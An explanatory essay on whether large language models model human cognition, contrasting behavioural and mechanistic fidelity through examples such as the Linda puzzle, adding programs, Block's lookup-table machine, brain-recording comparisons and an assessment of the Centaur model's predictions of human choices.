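# Are large language models accurate models of human cognition? Matching behaviour and matching mechanism

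## What is a language model, and in what sense could it model human thought?

A language model is a neural network trained to predict the next piece of text from the text before it. ChatGPT and similar chatbots run on such models. Psychologists and neuroscientists have run psychology experiments on language models, used them to predict how long readers spend on each word, and compared their internal activity with recordings from human brains. The models often match the human data. Researchers disagree about what this shows, partly because a model can match people in two ways. Behavioural fidelity is how closely a model's outputs match what people do, including their errors and their responses to changed conditions. Mechanistic fidelity is how closely, at a stated level of detail, the model's internal parts, steps and causal relations correspond to those that produce the behaviour in people.

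A well-known puzzle shows the difference. Participants read about Linda, who is outspoken, studied philosophy and cares about social justice. They then judge whether she is more likely to be a bank teller or a feminist bank teller. Many people choose the feminist bank teller, which cannot be right because every feminist bank teller is also a bank teller. *GPT-ology, Computational Models, Silicon Sampling* (Ong, 2024) recounts that GPT-3, a language model OpenAI released in 2020, made the same error. People may go wrong because the description sounds more like a feminist than like a bank teller. The model may have gone wrong for a similar reason, if the words of the description often occur near "feminist" in ordinary text. But psychologists have printed this puzzle many times, so the model's training text may have contained it along with the usual human answer. The model's error is consistent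 with either explanation.

### How a transformer turns text into a prediction

Nearly all current language models are transformers, a type of neural network introduced in 2017. A transformer cuts text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, so "running" may become "run" and "ning". Each token in the model's vocabulary has its own list of hundreds or thousands of numbers. The model passes these lists through a stack of layers, and each layer changes them. The list that a layer computes for a token in its context is called an activation, or embedding.

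The model uses context through units called attention heads. *Start Making Sense(s)* (2025) describes a head as a set of three matrices, named query, key and value. Each matrix is a table of learned numbers that turns one list of numbers into another. The head computes a query for the current token, and a key and a value for that token and every earlier one. It multiplies the query by each key, entry by entry, and adds up the products to get one score per token. It converts the scores into positive weights that sum to 1. It then multiplies each value by its weight and adds up the results, and the layer adds this sum to the current token's activation. Earlier tokens with high scores therefore change the activation most. After the last layer, the model converts the activation into a probability for every token in its vocabulary.

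During training, the model receives a large body of text and, at each point, assigns a probability to the token that actually comes next. The negative logarithm of that probability is the token's surprisal. In base 2, a token with probability 1/2 has a surprisal of 1, and one with probability 1/8 has a surprisal of 3. Training adjusts the weights step by step to lower the average surprisal. Nobody writes rules of grammar into the network. English speakers say "he drove her crazy" but not "he drove her sad". *Unifying the structures of language in a neural population code* (Nastase, Zada and colleagues, 2026) uses this contrast to show how a model can learn such a restriction from usage alone.

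The word "mouse" has the same entry in a language model's vocabulary whether it means the animal or the computer device, so any difference in how the layers represent it must come from context. Scott, Pat and Liesaputra (2026), in *Divergent large language model predictions from convergent representations in ambiguous word pairs*, followed words like this through three models. At each layer they measured the cosine distance between a word's two activations, one for each meaning. This distance is 0 when both lists of numbers point in the same direction. In GPT-2, a small model from 2019, the average distance rose from 0.06 in the early layers to 0.19 in the middle ones, then fell to 0.15 in the late ones. But the KL divergence between the next-word predictions, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another, kept rising, from 1.4 to 8.6 to 16. The larger models showed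 much the same pattern.

Scott and colleagues then took a word's activation from one sentence, inserted it into the other, and let the model finish. When they did this in the middle layers, 56 to 79 percent of the ten most likely next tokens matched those of the sentence the activation came from. In the late layers about 95 percent matched, but that is less informative because little computation remains between a late layer and the output. The averages are also rough, because in some sentences the words that settle the meaning come after the ambiguous word ("The bank of the river was muddy"), and a model that works from left to right can't use them when it processes that word. Still, two activations can point in similar directions and lead to very different predictions. Anyone who compares activations with brain activity has to choose a layer and a measure, and the choice can change the result.

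Next-word training produces a base model, which treats a question as text to continue and may follow it with more questions. Developers therefore train the model further, first with supervised fine-tuning, in which it learns to imitate good responses to instructions. The next stage is reinforcement learning from human feedback. People rank the model's answers, a separate network learns to predict the rankings, and the language model's weights change so that answers the network scores highly become more probable (*From Tokens To Agents*, 2026). In mathematics and programming, a program can instead check the answer and supply the reward, as *What Broke & Why* (2026), a handbook on this kind of training, explains.

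A trained chatbot no longer simply reflects the text that people wrote, so a comparison with people may give different results for a base model and for the chatbot that developers made from it. Ong notes that GPT models asked for a sad story in the first person tended to add a happy ending, and suspects that human feedback may be the cause.

### Four uses of the word "model"

Cognitive scientists use language models in at least four ways, and a model can succeed in one and fail in another.

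Some researchers use a language model in place of human participants, a practice known as silicon sampling. They give it a survey or an economic game, often with a short biography of the person it should imitate, and treat its answers as data. This works if the answers have the same distribution as those of the people they replace, with the same averages, spread and differences between groups. Ong raises two doubts. First, a stand-in would be most useful for groups that are hard to recruit, but these groups are also scarce in the training text, so the model may reproduce a stereotype of them. Second, a model's output may be closer to a population average than to any one member's answer, in which case collecting a thousand answers from it would not be equivalent to surveying a thousand people.

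A predictor of behaviour has the narrower task of forecasting human measurements, and it need not work as a mind does. The researcher computes a quantity from the model and uses it to make the forecast. Surprisal can forecast reading times, and the distance between activations can forecast how typical people find a member of a category. Shah, Warstadt and colleagues (2026), in *On the use of foundation models in cognitive science*, call the assumed connection between the model's quantity and the human measurement a linking hypothesis. They warn that a model may fit people well under one linking hypothesis and badly under another. A good predictor is accurate for new people and new material, and does better than simpler methods such as counts of short word sequences. It should also predict the contrast that an experiment was designed to test, which a model can miss even when it fits the data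 well on average.

Other researchers propose a language model as a theory of how the mind, or part of it, works. Nastase and colleagues propose such a theory for language. They argue that brains and language models both encode sound, grammar and meaning together, in patterns of activity across many units, and that both learn from the statistics of language use. A theory like this needs mechanistic as well as behavioural fidelity.

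Shah and colleagues use a reasoning test to show what a language model must do to support a theory of human reasoning. In Raven's Progressive Matrices, people complete a grid of shapes by working out a hidden rule. Webb and colleagues rewrote the grids as digits, and a language model chose the missing entries about as well as people did. This shows that a network of this kind can do the task. To support the theory, the model would also have to do worse on the problems that people find hard and make similar mistakes. Researchers would then have to disable the parts of the model that should produce this ability according to the theory, and check that performance falls as predicted.

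Finally, researchers can experiment on a language model in ways they cannot with a child. They can decide exactly what text it learns from, or remove one component and run the same sentence again. Ong describes a network that learned from the sound and video of a camera worn by a single infant over several months, and picked up some links between words and what they refer to. Such a result can show that a given input is enough for a certain kind of learning. A failure shows much less, because a better network may later succeed with the same input. An experiment of this sort also succeeds if it produces a hypothesis that later holds up in people.

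### Two ways of recording the brain

Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) measures changes in blood oxygen levels, which follow changes in the activity of nearby neurons. It covers the whole brain and needs no surgery, but it is slow. In *The language network responds robustly to sentences across tasks*, Gao, Cheung and colleagues (2026) recorded one image every two seconds while participants read words that appeared for 400 milliseconds each, so five words went by during each image. The blood also takes several seconds to respond, which further blurs the effects of neighbouring words. Each image consisted of blocks called voxels, about 2 by 2 by 4 millimetres, each containing a very large number of neurons.

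Intracranial electrodes sit on or inside the brain and record electrical activity directly. *The “Podcast” ECoG dataset for modeling neural activity during natural language comprehension* (Zada, Nastase and colleagues, 2025) provides recordings from nine epilepsy patients who listened to a 30-minute story of just over 5,000 words. The data contain 512 readings per second, or roughly 180 for each word. But the 1,330 electrodes covered only parts of the brain, and clinicians chose their positions for each patient's treatment, without regard to research.

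The samples are often small. *Spurious alignment between large language models and brains* describes a dataset of 97 language-responsive electrodes from five people, with 47 of the electrodes in one person.

### The language network and the rest of cognition

Many comparisons between models and brains focus on the language network. *The language network as a natural kind* (Fedorenko, Ivanova and Regev, 2024) describes it as a set of areas in the frontal and temporal lobes, on the left side in most people, that respond to spoken, written and signed language. Its exact position varies from person to person, so researchers locate it in each participant with a scan that takes a few minutes. The participant reads sentences and lists of pronounceable nonwords such as "bizby", and the areas that respond more strongly to the sentences make up the network.

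The brain's language areas respond at least twice as strongly to language as to any other activity that Fedorenko and colleagues compared, including arithmetic and music. Other networks support much of the rest of human thought. The multiple demand network, in the frontal and parietal lobes, is active during many kinds of difficult tasks. The theory of mind network is active when people think about what someone else believes or wants.

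Logical reasoning is a hard test for this division because philosophers have long suspected that people reason in words. Kean, Fung and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence from formal logical reasoning*, gave participants easy and hard syllogisms. In an easy one, participants learn that if a block is large, it is not yellow, and that the block is large. They then judge whether it follows that the block is not yellow. In a hard one, they learn instead that the block is yellow and have to work backwards to its size. Participants had more difficulty with the hard syllogisms, but the language network responded equally to both kinds. Other frontal and parietal areas responded more to the hard ones.

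Kean and colleagues also tested two patients with extensive damage to the left side of the brain. Neither could reliably work out who did what to whom in a sentence like "The diver splashed the dolphin". When they had to find the rule behind a series of number lists, one solved 19 of 25 problems and the other 39 of 40, about as many as healthy participants.

These results come from only two patients and leave open whether children need language to learn to reason. *Neural basis of linguistic factors involved in thought*, a study of native signers, argues instead that linguistic processes support logical reasoning, and that people may still use language internally when a test uses pictures. The patients are the best evidence against this view in adults, since they reasoned well after losing most of their grammar.

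Casto, Fedorenko and colleagues (2025), in *What does it mean to understand language?*, argue that the language network gives people only a shallow understanding of what they read. The network responds as strongly to "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously" as to a sensible sentence. They propose that for deeper understanding, it has to pass information to systems that represent other minds, physical objects or places. The evidence is good for the theory of mind network and much weaker for most of the other systems.

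If a language model's activations perfectly predicted the activity of the language network, the model would match a system that parses sentences and forms a rough idea of their meaning. In the syllogism experiment, the language network processed the premises, and other areas did the extra work of deduction. *Dissociating language and thought in large language models* (Mahowald, Ivanova et al., 2023) distinguishes formal competence, which is knowledge of linguistic rules and patterns, from functional competence, which is the ability to understand and use language in the world. Current language models have a good deal of both. Comparing them with the language network can test only whether they handle language as people do. To test whether they also reason as people do, researchers need recordings from other brain networks while people solve problems.

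Brain recordings are harder to interpret when people reason while they read. When Gao and colleagues had 52 people read under six task conditions, the language network responded strongly to sentences in all of them. The multiple demand network also responded when participants had a task to perform, and it responded to nonwords as well as sentences. An experiment that adds a reasoning task to reading therefore records at least two systems, which researchers have to separate before comparing either one with a model.

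## Why is matching behaviour not the same as matching mechanism?

Three computer programs could all add any two whole numbers from 0 to 99 correctly, each by a different method. The table program stores 10,000 answers, one for each pair, and looks up the one it needs. The counting program starts at the first number and adds 1 repeatedly, 38 times if the second number is 38. The column program uses the method children learn at school. To add 47 and 38, it adds 7 and 8 to get 15, writes the 5 and carries the 1. It then adds the 1 to 4 and 3 to get 8, which gives 85.

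Someone who sees only the answers can't tell the programs apart. Differences appear when the numbers get longer, when an observer times the programs, or when something inside them breaks.

| | Table program | Counting program | Column program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work for 47 + 2 | one look-up | 2 steps | 2 columns |
| Work for 47 + 38 | one look-up | 38 steps | 2 columns and a carry |
| Work for 347 + 138 | no stored answer | 138 steps | 3 columns and a carry |
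| Example of a fault | one entry is missing | 61 follows 59 | the carried 1 gets lost |
| Effect of the fault | one sum has no answer | sums that count past 59 come out 1 too high | sums that need a carry come out too low |

With these faults, the counting program gives 86 for 47 + 38 and the column program gives 75. A person who adds two-digit numbers correctly gives the same answers as all three working programs, so correct answers alone don't show which program best models that person.

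### Turing's test and the giant table

In 1950 the mathematician Alan Turing proposed a test of intelligence that relies on behaviour alone. As the philosopher Ned Block describes it in *The Mind as the Software of the Brain*, a judge exchanges typed messages with a computer and a person in separate rooms, and the computer passes if the judge can't tell which is which. Turing accepted that a machine might think very differently from a person. He claimed only that a machine that passed should count as intelligent, so even on his view, passing doesn't show that a machine works as people do.

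Some very simple programs have done well in tests of this kind. ELIZA, which Joseph Weizenbaum wrote in the 1960s, imitates a therapist. It searches each message for keywords such as "father" and returns a prepared reply, or turns the user's sentence into a question. At a contest in Boston in 1991, five of ten judges mistook a version of it for a person. Dawson (2022) points out in *What Is Cognitive Psychology?* that Weizenbaum did not intend ELIZA as a model of how people understand language.

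Block imagines a vastly larger version of the table program. A one-hour typed conversation has a maximum length, so the number of possible conversations is finite. Programmers could in principle write down everything a judge might type first, each with a sensible reply in the style of Block's imaginary Aunt Bubbles. They would then do the same for everything the judge might type next, and so on to the end of the hour. The machine would look up the conversation so far and return the stored reply. It would do as well in the test as Aunt Bubbles, but Block says it has "the intelligence of a jukebox".

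Block answers a possible charge of chauvinism by saying that he doesn't require an intelligent machine to process information as people do. He objects that looking up replies is an unintelligent way to hold a conversation, whether or not people do it. His argument is therefore about intelligence, and whether a machine works as people do is a separate question. For example, counting up from 47 and carrying are both sensible ways to add, but they are different mechanisms.

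The Aunt Bubbles machine also could not exist, because no physical store could hold that many conversations. Block accepts this because he is attacking a definition of intelligence, and a definition has to hold in imaginary cases too. But the limit on storage is useful for studying real systems. A table of sums for numbers of up to two digits needs 10,000 entries, while one for numbers of up to 20 digits would need about 10<sup>40</sup>. A system that reliably adds such long numbers can't be using a complete table. Testing a wide enough range of behaviour can therefore rule out some mechanisms, although it rarely leaves only one.

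### What a matching mechanism has to share

The philosopher Hilary Putnam introduced functionalism in 1960. In *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS*, Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues (2026) explain that functionalism defines a mental state by its relations to inputs, outputs and other mental states. A computer chip and a pupil with a pencil can therefore use the same method of addition, even though they are made of different materials. But their internal states must be related in the same way, and the table program has no state that plays the part of the carried 1. Da Pelo and colleagues object to a more radical version of functionalism, which treats matching inputs and outputs as enough. They think much current AI research assumes this version without argument.

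The neuroscientist David Marr distinguished three levels at which a theory can describe a system. Varma (2014), in *The subjective meaning of cognitive architecture*, notes that Allen Newell, Zenon Pylyshyn and John Anderson made similar divisions in their work on the overall design of the mind. According to LibreTexts' *Implementing Architectures*, the computational level specifies which output goes with each input, and the algorithmic level gives the procedure. The implementation level covers the physical parts that carry out the procedure. The three adding programs agree at the computational level for two-digit numbers but differ at the algorithmic level, even if they all run on the same chip.

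In *What is Cognitive Science?*, Pylyshyn uses a calculator to show that different questions need answers at different levels. If the printing is faint, the explanation is electrical or mechanical. But if the calculator takes longer to find the logarithm of a large number than of a small one, yet adds large and small numbers equally fast, the explanation has to describe the method it uses. If it is especially fast at finding the logarithm of 1, it may have that answer stored.

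Pylyshyn called two systems weakly equivalent if they produce the same outputs from the same inputs. Dawson explains that strongly equivalent systems must also use the same algorithm, built from the same basic operations. Two programs that add numbers column by column and carry in the same way are still not strongly equivalent if one looks up 7 + 8 in a table of single-digit sums and the other counts up from 7.

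Kaplan and Craver set out a related requirement for models of the brain in *The Explanatory Force of Dynamical and Mathematical Models in Neuroscience* (2011). They argue that a model explains something only if its variables correspond to parts, activities or organisation in the mechanism responsible, and the dependencies between the variables correspond to causal relations between those parts. In the column program, one variable holds the carried 1, and the tens digit of the answer depends on it. For the program to explain how a pupil adds, something in the pupil's brain must hold the carry and affect what the pupil writes in the tens column. In *When mechanistic models explain*, Craver gives examples of models that fail this requirement. Ptolemy's astronomy traces the paths of the planets without explaining them. A machine made from a Tinkertoy construction set can play noughts and crosses,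 but nobody thinks its gears explain how people play.

Some philosophers think the requirement is too strong. Ross, in *Dynamical Models and Explanation*, discusses the view that mathematical models can explain neural systems without referring to their underlying mechanisms. *Minimal models and canonical neural computations* (2014) presents work in computational neuroscience that is hard to fit into Kaplan and Craver's scheme. These critics may be right about explanation in general. A mathematical argument could explain why longer numbers take more work to add, whatever the method. But it couldn't support a claim of mechanistic fidelity, which is that a person and a program use the same method.

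Da Pelo and colleagues use the term "ascription fallacy" for the mistake of assuming that, because a model performs as people do, the theory that explains people's answers also explains the model's. Their main example is Centaur, a language model that Binz and colleagues fine-tuned on more than ten million human choices from 160 psychology experiments. Centaur was trained to predict what people chose, so its success at this is unsurprising whatever its mechanism. Other language models came close to it on one task without the same training. *Six Fallacies in Substituting Large Language Models for Human Participants* lists a similar mistake, "interpreting alignment as explanation".

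Matching behaviour is still some evidence of a matching mechanism. If a model had never encountered human choices but made the same strange errors as people on new problems, a shared mechanism would be one good explanation. A match is weaker evidence when developers trained the model to produce it.

### Five tests, from answers to interventions

The easiest test of a model is whether it produces the same outputs as people. If it does, it computes the same function over the inputs researchers tried. This test rules out models that can't do the task, but it doesn't distinguish between different methods that produce the same outputs. Dawson describes PARRY, a program that imitated a person with paranoid schizophrenia. In 1972, psychiatrists couldn't reliably tell its conversations from those of real patients, but this was not evidence that it produced its replies the way a patient does.

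Developers can also select models for their outputs. *No Such Thing as a General Learner* (Chemla and Nefdt, 2024) points out that developers have tried a vast number of language models and kept those that did best on benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions. A benchmark therefore influences which designs developers keep, even if no model trains on its questions. A current model's success on a well-known grammar test partly reflects this selection.

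A stricter test compares errors and performance on new kinds of problem. A pupil who writes 75 for 47 + 38 has probably forgotten to carry. Dawson describes a study in which people who glimpsed letters mistook E for F more often than F for E. This makes sense if the visual system collects the strokes of a letter separately, because an E with one missing stroke looks like an F. A model that mistook each letter for the other equally often could make as many errors as people do and still fail to match their pattern of errors.

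If a model makes the same errors as people, it is probably sensitive to the same features of the problem. But it may instead have copied the errors, as GPT-3 may have done with the Linda puzzle. Similarly, a programmer could enter the pupil's wrong answers in the table program. New problems help to expose copying. If 347 + 138 is not in the table, the pupil who forgets to carry will still write 475, but the program will have no answer.

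Researchers also need to test more than one kind of problem. Chemla and Nefdt note that a large network can hold two separate mechanisms and direct each input to one of them. For example, it could look up the answers to short sums and work out long ones by carrying. People may do something similar, since most adults remember the answer to 2 + 3 rather than working it out.

Response times can distinguish methods that give identical answers. Dawson recounts an experiment by Saul Sternberg in which people memorised a short list and then said whether a given item was on it. If they went through the list and stopped when they found the item, they would check about half the list on average before saying "yes", and all of it before saying "no". Each extra item on the list would therefore delay a "yes" by half as much as a "no". Sternberg found that each extra item delayed both answers equally, and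 concluded that people search the whole list every time.

A model matches people's timing when the work it needs grows with difficulty in the same way as their response times. But people's timing can also depend on what they think the experimenter wants. Stephen Kosslyn asked people to picture a map and shift their attention from one place to another. They took longer when the places were further apart, as if they were travelling across an inner picture. Liam Bannon got the same result, but suspected that it came from the instruction to press a button on "arriving". When he asked people for the compass direction of the second place from the first, distance no longer affected their timing.

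Researchers can predict a reaction time from a program only if they also assume how long the brain takes for each step. *Confirmation and the Computational Paradigm*, a philosophical paper, argues that timing and verbal reports can't decide between rival programs unless the programs' states correspond to types of brain state. If so, psychologists have to study the procedure and the brain together. According to *place of time in cognition* (2020), many models of categorisation and memory make no predictions about time.

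Timing is even harder to compare for a language model. Its speed depends on the hardware, and it passes easy and difficult words through the same number of layers. Researchers therefore use surprisal or another quantity in place of time. A good fit shows that the model can predict which words slow people down, although the model itself doesn't slow down at them.

Researchers can also compare the intermediate states of a model with those of a person. Newell and Herbert Simon had a participant think aloud while solving the puzzle DONALD + GERALD = ROBERT, in which each letter stands for a digit and D is 5. They used the transcript to draw a graph of 238 points, each representing a state of the participant's knowledge. They then derived 14 rules and built a program from them that accounted for about 80 percent of the graph. This shows that a few rules can describe one person's work, but because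 the rules came from the same transcript, it is weak evidence about how anyone else would solve the puzzle.

Brain recordings can reveal intermediate states that people can't report. If a model's activations match them, the model and the brain probably represent some of the same distinctions. But either system may contain information that it doesn't use. Suppose an engineer connects a lamp to the table program, and the lamp lights up exactly when a sum needs a carry. The program would give the same answers without the lamp.

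The strictest test is to change something inside a system and see how its answers change. Forcing the carry to 0 in the column program changes its answer to 47 + 38 from 85 to 75, and forcing it to 1 changes its answer to 42 + 31 from 73 to 83. Switching the table program's lamp on or off doesn't change any answer. If equivalent changes in a person had the same effects as in the column program, this would be strong evidence that both hold a carry and use it in the same way. It would not show how each of them adds 7 and 8, or whether they use another method for other sums. Researchers can make such precise changes inside a language model while it adds, but in people they often have to rely on injuries, which affect far more than one carried digit.

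Internal evidence has its own weaknesses. In *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, Friedman and Duede (2026) argue that identifying states like beliefs and intentions from a language model's activations alone is too fragile a method, and that researchers need to ground the search for such states in behaviour.

A model can also fail an easy test and still share much of the mechanism. The column program with a broken carry is closer to the method of a pupil who adds correctly than the table program is, even though it gives many wrong answers and the table program gives none.

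### How much detail should a model share?

No model could match a person at every level of detail, and a perfect match would be of little use. Arturo Rosenblueth and Norbert Wiener joked in 1945 that the best physical model of a cat is "another, or preferably the same, cat". A second cat would be as hard to understand as the first. Da Pelo and colleagues also cite Pylyshyn's 1979 remark that any program with the right outputs would count as a model if modellers accepted no restrictions, but that they would have to reproduce a whole human being if they accepted every possible restriction. Pointing out that a language model runs on chips and has no blood supply is therefore a poor objection. A critic has to show that the missing detail matters for the behaviour in question.

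How much detail a model needs depends on what it has to explain. A model that explains why some pupils write 75 for 47 + 38 has to include carrying, but it can treat 7 + 8 as a single step. If it also has to explain why a pupil takes longer over 7 + 8 than over 2 + 1, it needs a method for adding single digits.

Cao and Yamins (2021), in *Explanatory models in neuroscience*, develop Kaplan and Craver's requirement into two conditions, using the monkey visual system as their main example. The first is that the model must run, meaning that it must produce the behaviour researchers want to explain when given new inputs of the kind the real system receives. A diagram with one box for each visual area fails because it can't turn the pixels of a photograph into the name of an object. A model that can do this needs many units within each area. Researchers can therefore discover which details a model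 needs by trying to run it.

The second condition is that researchers must map the model onto a brain in the same way as they map one brain onto another. No two monkeys have exactly the same neurons, so in the higher visual areas it is unrealistic to pair them off one by one. Researchers often assume instead that they can reproduce the response of a neuron in one monkey with a weighted sum of responses from another:

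r(x) = a₁s₁(x) + a₂s₂(x) + … + aₙsₙ(x)

Here r(x) is the response of a neuron in the first monkey to image x, and s₁(x) to sₙ(x) are the responses of neurons in the same area of the second monkey. The weights a₁ to aₙ stay the same for every image. To test a model, researchers replace the second monkey's responses with those of the model's units. Even another monkey's neurons don't give a perfect prediction, so Cao and Yamins propose that a model is good enough if it predicts a monkey's neurons as well as another monkey's neurons do.

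A weighted sum is useful here because it cannot reproduce the transformations that each stage of vision applies to its input. The model has to perform those transformations itself before the sum can fit. By this measure, the same area in two monkeys is much more alike than two different areas in one monkey. The condition also excludes some models whose behaviour matches perfectly. For example, a network with one enormous layer can approximate anything that a network with many layers does, but it has no separate stages to match the successive areas of the brain.

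Cao and Yamins acknowledge that nobody has enough data to confirm that a weighted sum is the right standard. It may be too loose, because some visual areas contain large groups of neurons that respond to faces, and a weighted sum can hide the fact that a model has only a few such units by giving them large weights. A good fit also doesn't show whether the activity causes the behaviour, so it tests representations and can't replace an intervention. But the two conditions make claims of mechanistic fidelity easier to check, because anyone making one can state which behaviour the model has to produce and how loose a mapping to the brain is acceptable.

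### Can plausibility be scored?

Antonio Lieto proposed the Minimal Cognitive Grid in 2021 to rate how closely an artificial system resembles a natural one. Donvito and Lieto (2026) gave it a mathematical form in *Structural Ranking of the Cognitive Plausibility of Computational Models of Analogy*. Da Pelo and colleagues, including Lieto, applied that form to Centaur. The grid has three dimensions. The functional/structural ratio depends on how many mechanisms from a theory of human cognition the model contains. Generality is the range of the model's abilities. Performance match compares its accuracy, errors and response times with those of people. The score runs from 0 to 1, with half the weight on the functional/structural ratio and a quarter on each of the other two dimensions.

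Centaur scored 0.42 overall. Da Pelo and colleagues based its structure and performance scores on the two-step task, a game in which the player chooses between two rockets. Each rocket usually flies to one planet but sometimes to another. The player then chooses an alien on that planet, who may give them treasure. Da Pelo and colleagues drew four requirements from research on how people play this game. A model should learn from each outcome as it happens, use the chances of reaching each planet to evaluate the rockets, keep relevant information in memory until the outcome, and have a limited memory, as people do. They judged that Centaur met only the requirement to keep information in memory, which had a weight of one sixth, so it scored 0.17 for structure.

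The formula for this score is more complicated than it needs to be. It divides the weighted share of requirements the model fails by the share it meets, then inverts and rescales the result. If S is the share the model meets, the score is (S + 0.01)/1.01, which is almost equal to S, as Donvito and Lieto acknowledge. The score is therefore only as good as the list of requirements and the yes-or-no verdict on each.

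The verdicts are open to dispute. Centaur failed the learning requirement because its weights stay fixed during the game. But its input includes the earlier rounds, so each outcome can change its later activations and choices, and a defender could count this as learning. If Da Pelo and colleagues accepted this, Centaur's structure score would rise to about 0.5 and its overall score to nearly 0.6. They varied the weights in their formulas by 30 percent, which gave overall scores between 0.32 and 0.51, but they did not vary the verdicts.

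The requirements also depend on which theories researchers choose. For analogy and metaphor, Donvito and Lieto take four requirements from structure-mapping theory, which holds that people align the relations in one situation with those in another. They take two more from a theory that treats metaphors as statements about categories, so that "My lawyer is a shark" places the lawyer in a category of vicious beings. They judge every model by all six, so with equal weights, a model that met only the four structure-mapping requirements would score about 0.67, even if structure mapping were the correct account of how people think. The score measures agreement with the chosen theories, which amounts to likeness to people only if those theories are right.

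Generality is easier to score, but researchers can learn little about mechanism from it. Centaur received full marks for mathematics, reasoning and language, and none for vision or for sensing and moving. Its generality score was 0.37, because sensing and moving make up half of the score. Attaching a camera and a robot arm could raise the score without changing how Centaur plays the rocket game.

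Another problem is that the accuracy part of performance match barely distinguishes Centaur from a coin toss. The accuracy score is 1/(1 + d), where d is the difference between the model and a human baseline. Since the rocket game has no fixed right answers, Da Pelo and colleagues used the average surprisal of people's choices, calculated with natural logarithms. Centaur's average surprisal was 0.51, and that of the baseline, a conventional learning model fitted to human choices, was 0.58. The difference of 0.07 gives Centaur an accuracy score of 0.93. But a model that gave each option a probability of one half would have an average surprisal of 0.69, and so a score of 0.90. The formula also lowers Centaur's score for predicting people's choices better than the baseline did.

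Da Pelo and colleagues gave Centaur the maximum score for errors. Some people in the game repeat choices that were rewarded, others take account of where the rockets usually go, and Centaur's simulated players varied in much the same way. They did not score response time. Binz and colleagues had found that people respond more slowly when Centaur's predictions are spread more evenly across the options. Da Pelo and colleagues reply that any model that predicts choices well would show this, and that Centaur's own speed depends on its hardware. Their performance match of 0.96 is the average of accuracy and errors, so it leaves out response time, the measure that most easily distinguishes the three adding programs.

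The list of requirements is more useful than the score because each requirement suggests an experiment. Da Pelo and colleagues concluded from Centaur's design that it doesn't explicitly represent the probabilities of where the rockets will go. An experimenter could look for those probabilities in Centaur's activations, change them, and see whether it chooses a different rocket.

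## How well do language models predict what people do in experiments?

Psychologists usually build a separate model for each kind of experiment. Prospect theory, for example, predicts how people choose between gambles, but not how they learn, plan or explore. Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025), in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, tried to cover all of these with a single model, Centaur. They made it from Llama 3.1 70B, a base model from Meta with about 70 billion weights, and wrote that it can predict and simulate people in "any experiment expressible in natural language". Centaur predicts choices very well in experiments like those it was trained on. It is less clear how well it predicts choices in new ones, or whether it behaves like a participant when it has no real participant's choices to follow.

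### How Centaur learned from human choices

Binz and colleagues compiled Psych-101, a collection of data from 160 psychology experiments containing 10,681,650 choices by 60,092 people. They turned each person's session into a text that begins with the instructions and then lists every round in order. In one experiment, the participant repeatedly chooses between two slot machines, B and C. The text shows that the participant pressed C and lost 8 points, then pressed B and got 0 points. Other experiments include gambles, memory tests and a game in which people learn to forecast the weather from tarot cards.

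Llama then trained on these texts. Only its errors on the participants' choices counted, so it learned to predict what people chose and not how psychologists word their instructions. Binz and colleagues left Llama's own weights unchanged and added small matrices, called low-rank adapters, to its layers. With an adapter, one step inside a layer becomes:

Y = XW + αXL₁L₂

Here X is the list of numbers that enters the step, W is Llama's original matrix and Y is the result. L₁ reduces the list to eight numbers, L₂ expands it again, and α controls how much the adapter contributes. If W has 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns, it has a million entries, while L₁ and L₂ together have 16,000. Across the whole model, the adapters added 0.15 percent to the number of weights, so nearly all of Centaur's weights come from Llama. Training the adapters took about five days on one graphics processor.

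### How well it predicts new participants

To score Centaur, Binz and colleagues gave it a person's session up to a certain choice and recorded the probability it assigned to the option the person actually took. They did this for every choice and averaged the surprisal, using natural logarithms:

score = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p<sub>T</sub>) / T

T is the number of choices, and a lower score is better. A model that gives two options equal probabilities scores 0.69.

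Binz and colleagues used data from 90 percent of the participants in each experiment for training and the other 10 percent for testing. On the test participants, Centaur scored 0.44, compared with 0.56 for existing cognitive models and 0.58 for Llama without the extra training. Lower scores are better. A model would score 0.44 if it gave each choice people made a probability of 64 percent, and 0.56 if it gave each one 57 percent. Centaur did better than the cognitive models in all but one of the experiments where they could be compared.

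Two checks make other explanations for the gain less likely. Binz and colleagues looked for signs that Llama had memorised the experiments during its original training and found none. They also tested three versions of Llama that developers had fine-tuned for other purposes, such as following instructions. None predicted people better than Llama itself, so the improvement depends on the human data and not just on more training.

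The comparison with cognitive models is harder to interpret. These models have adjustable parameters, such as how quickly a person learns from a reward, and psychologists normally fit them to each person separately. Binz and colleagues fitted one set of parameters to everyone in the training data, because they wanted to predict the choices of people outside that data. Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025), in *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind*, point out that this puts the cognitive models at a disadvantage. By round 50, Centaur has 49 of the person's choices in its input and can adapt its predictions to that person's habits, whereas a cognitive model with shared parameters uses the same learning speed for everyone.

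Binz and colleagues estimated the noise ceiling for two experiments, which is the best score any model could reach given the randomness in people's responses. Centaur did substantially better than the estimated ceiling, and they attribute this to its use of context. For example, someone who has chosen the safer gamble ten times in a row will probably choose it again, and an estimate that treats each choice separately misses this.

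### How well it predicts new experiments

Binz and colleagues also tested Centaur on experiments that were not in Psych-101. One was the rocket game with a different story, in which players travel by magic carpet. Another, Maggie's farm, has three options, while the most similar games in Psych-101 have two. The last used reasoning problems based on the Law School Admission Test (LSAT), and Psych-101 contains no experiments on logical reasoning.

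| Test | Choices scored | Centaur | Llama | Cognitive model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New participants in Psych-101 experiments | 992,867 | 0.44 | 0.58 | 0.56 |
| Rocket game with magic carpets | 9,702 | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| Maggie's farm | 510,154 | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.98 |
| LSAT reasoning problems | 99,204 | 1.65 | 1.92 | none |

The result for Maggie's farm is impressive. Random guessing between three options would score 1.10, so the cognitive model, whose parameters came from a two-option game, was not much better than chance. The reasoning result is much less impressive than the gap between Centaur and Llama suggests. Real LSAT questions have five answers. If the experiment kept all five, random guessing would score 1.61, slightly better than Centaur. Fine-tuning may then have helped mainly by making Llama less confident in wrong predictions, which this score penalizes heavily.

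Binz and colleagues report that Centaur also predicted behaviour well in six more kinds of experiment, including moral dilemmas and economic games, and that smaller models and models without fine-tuning did so less consistently.

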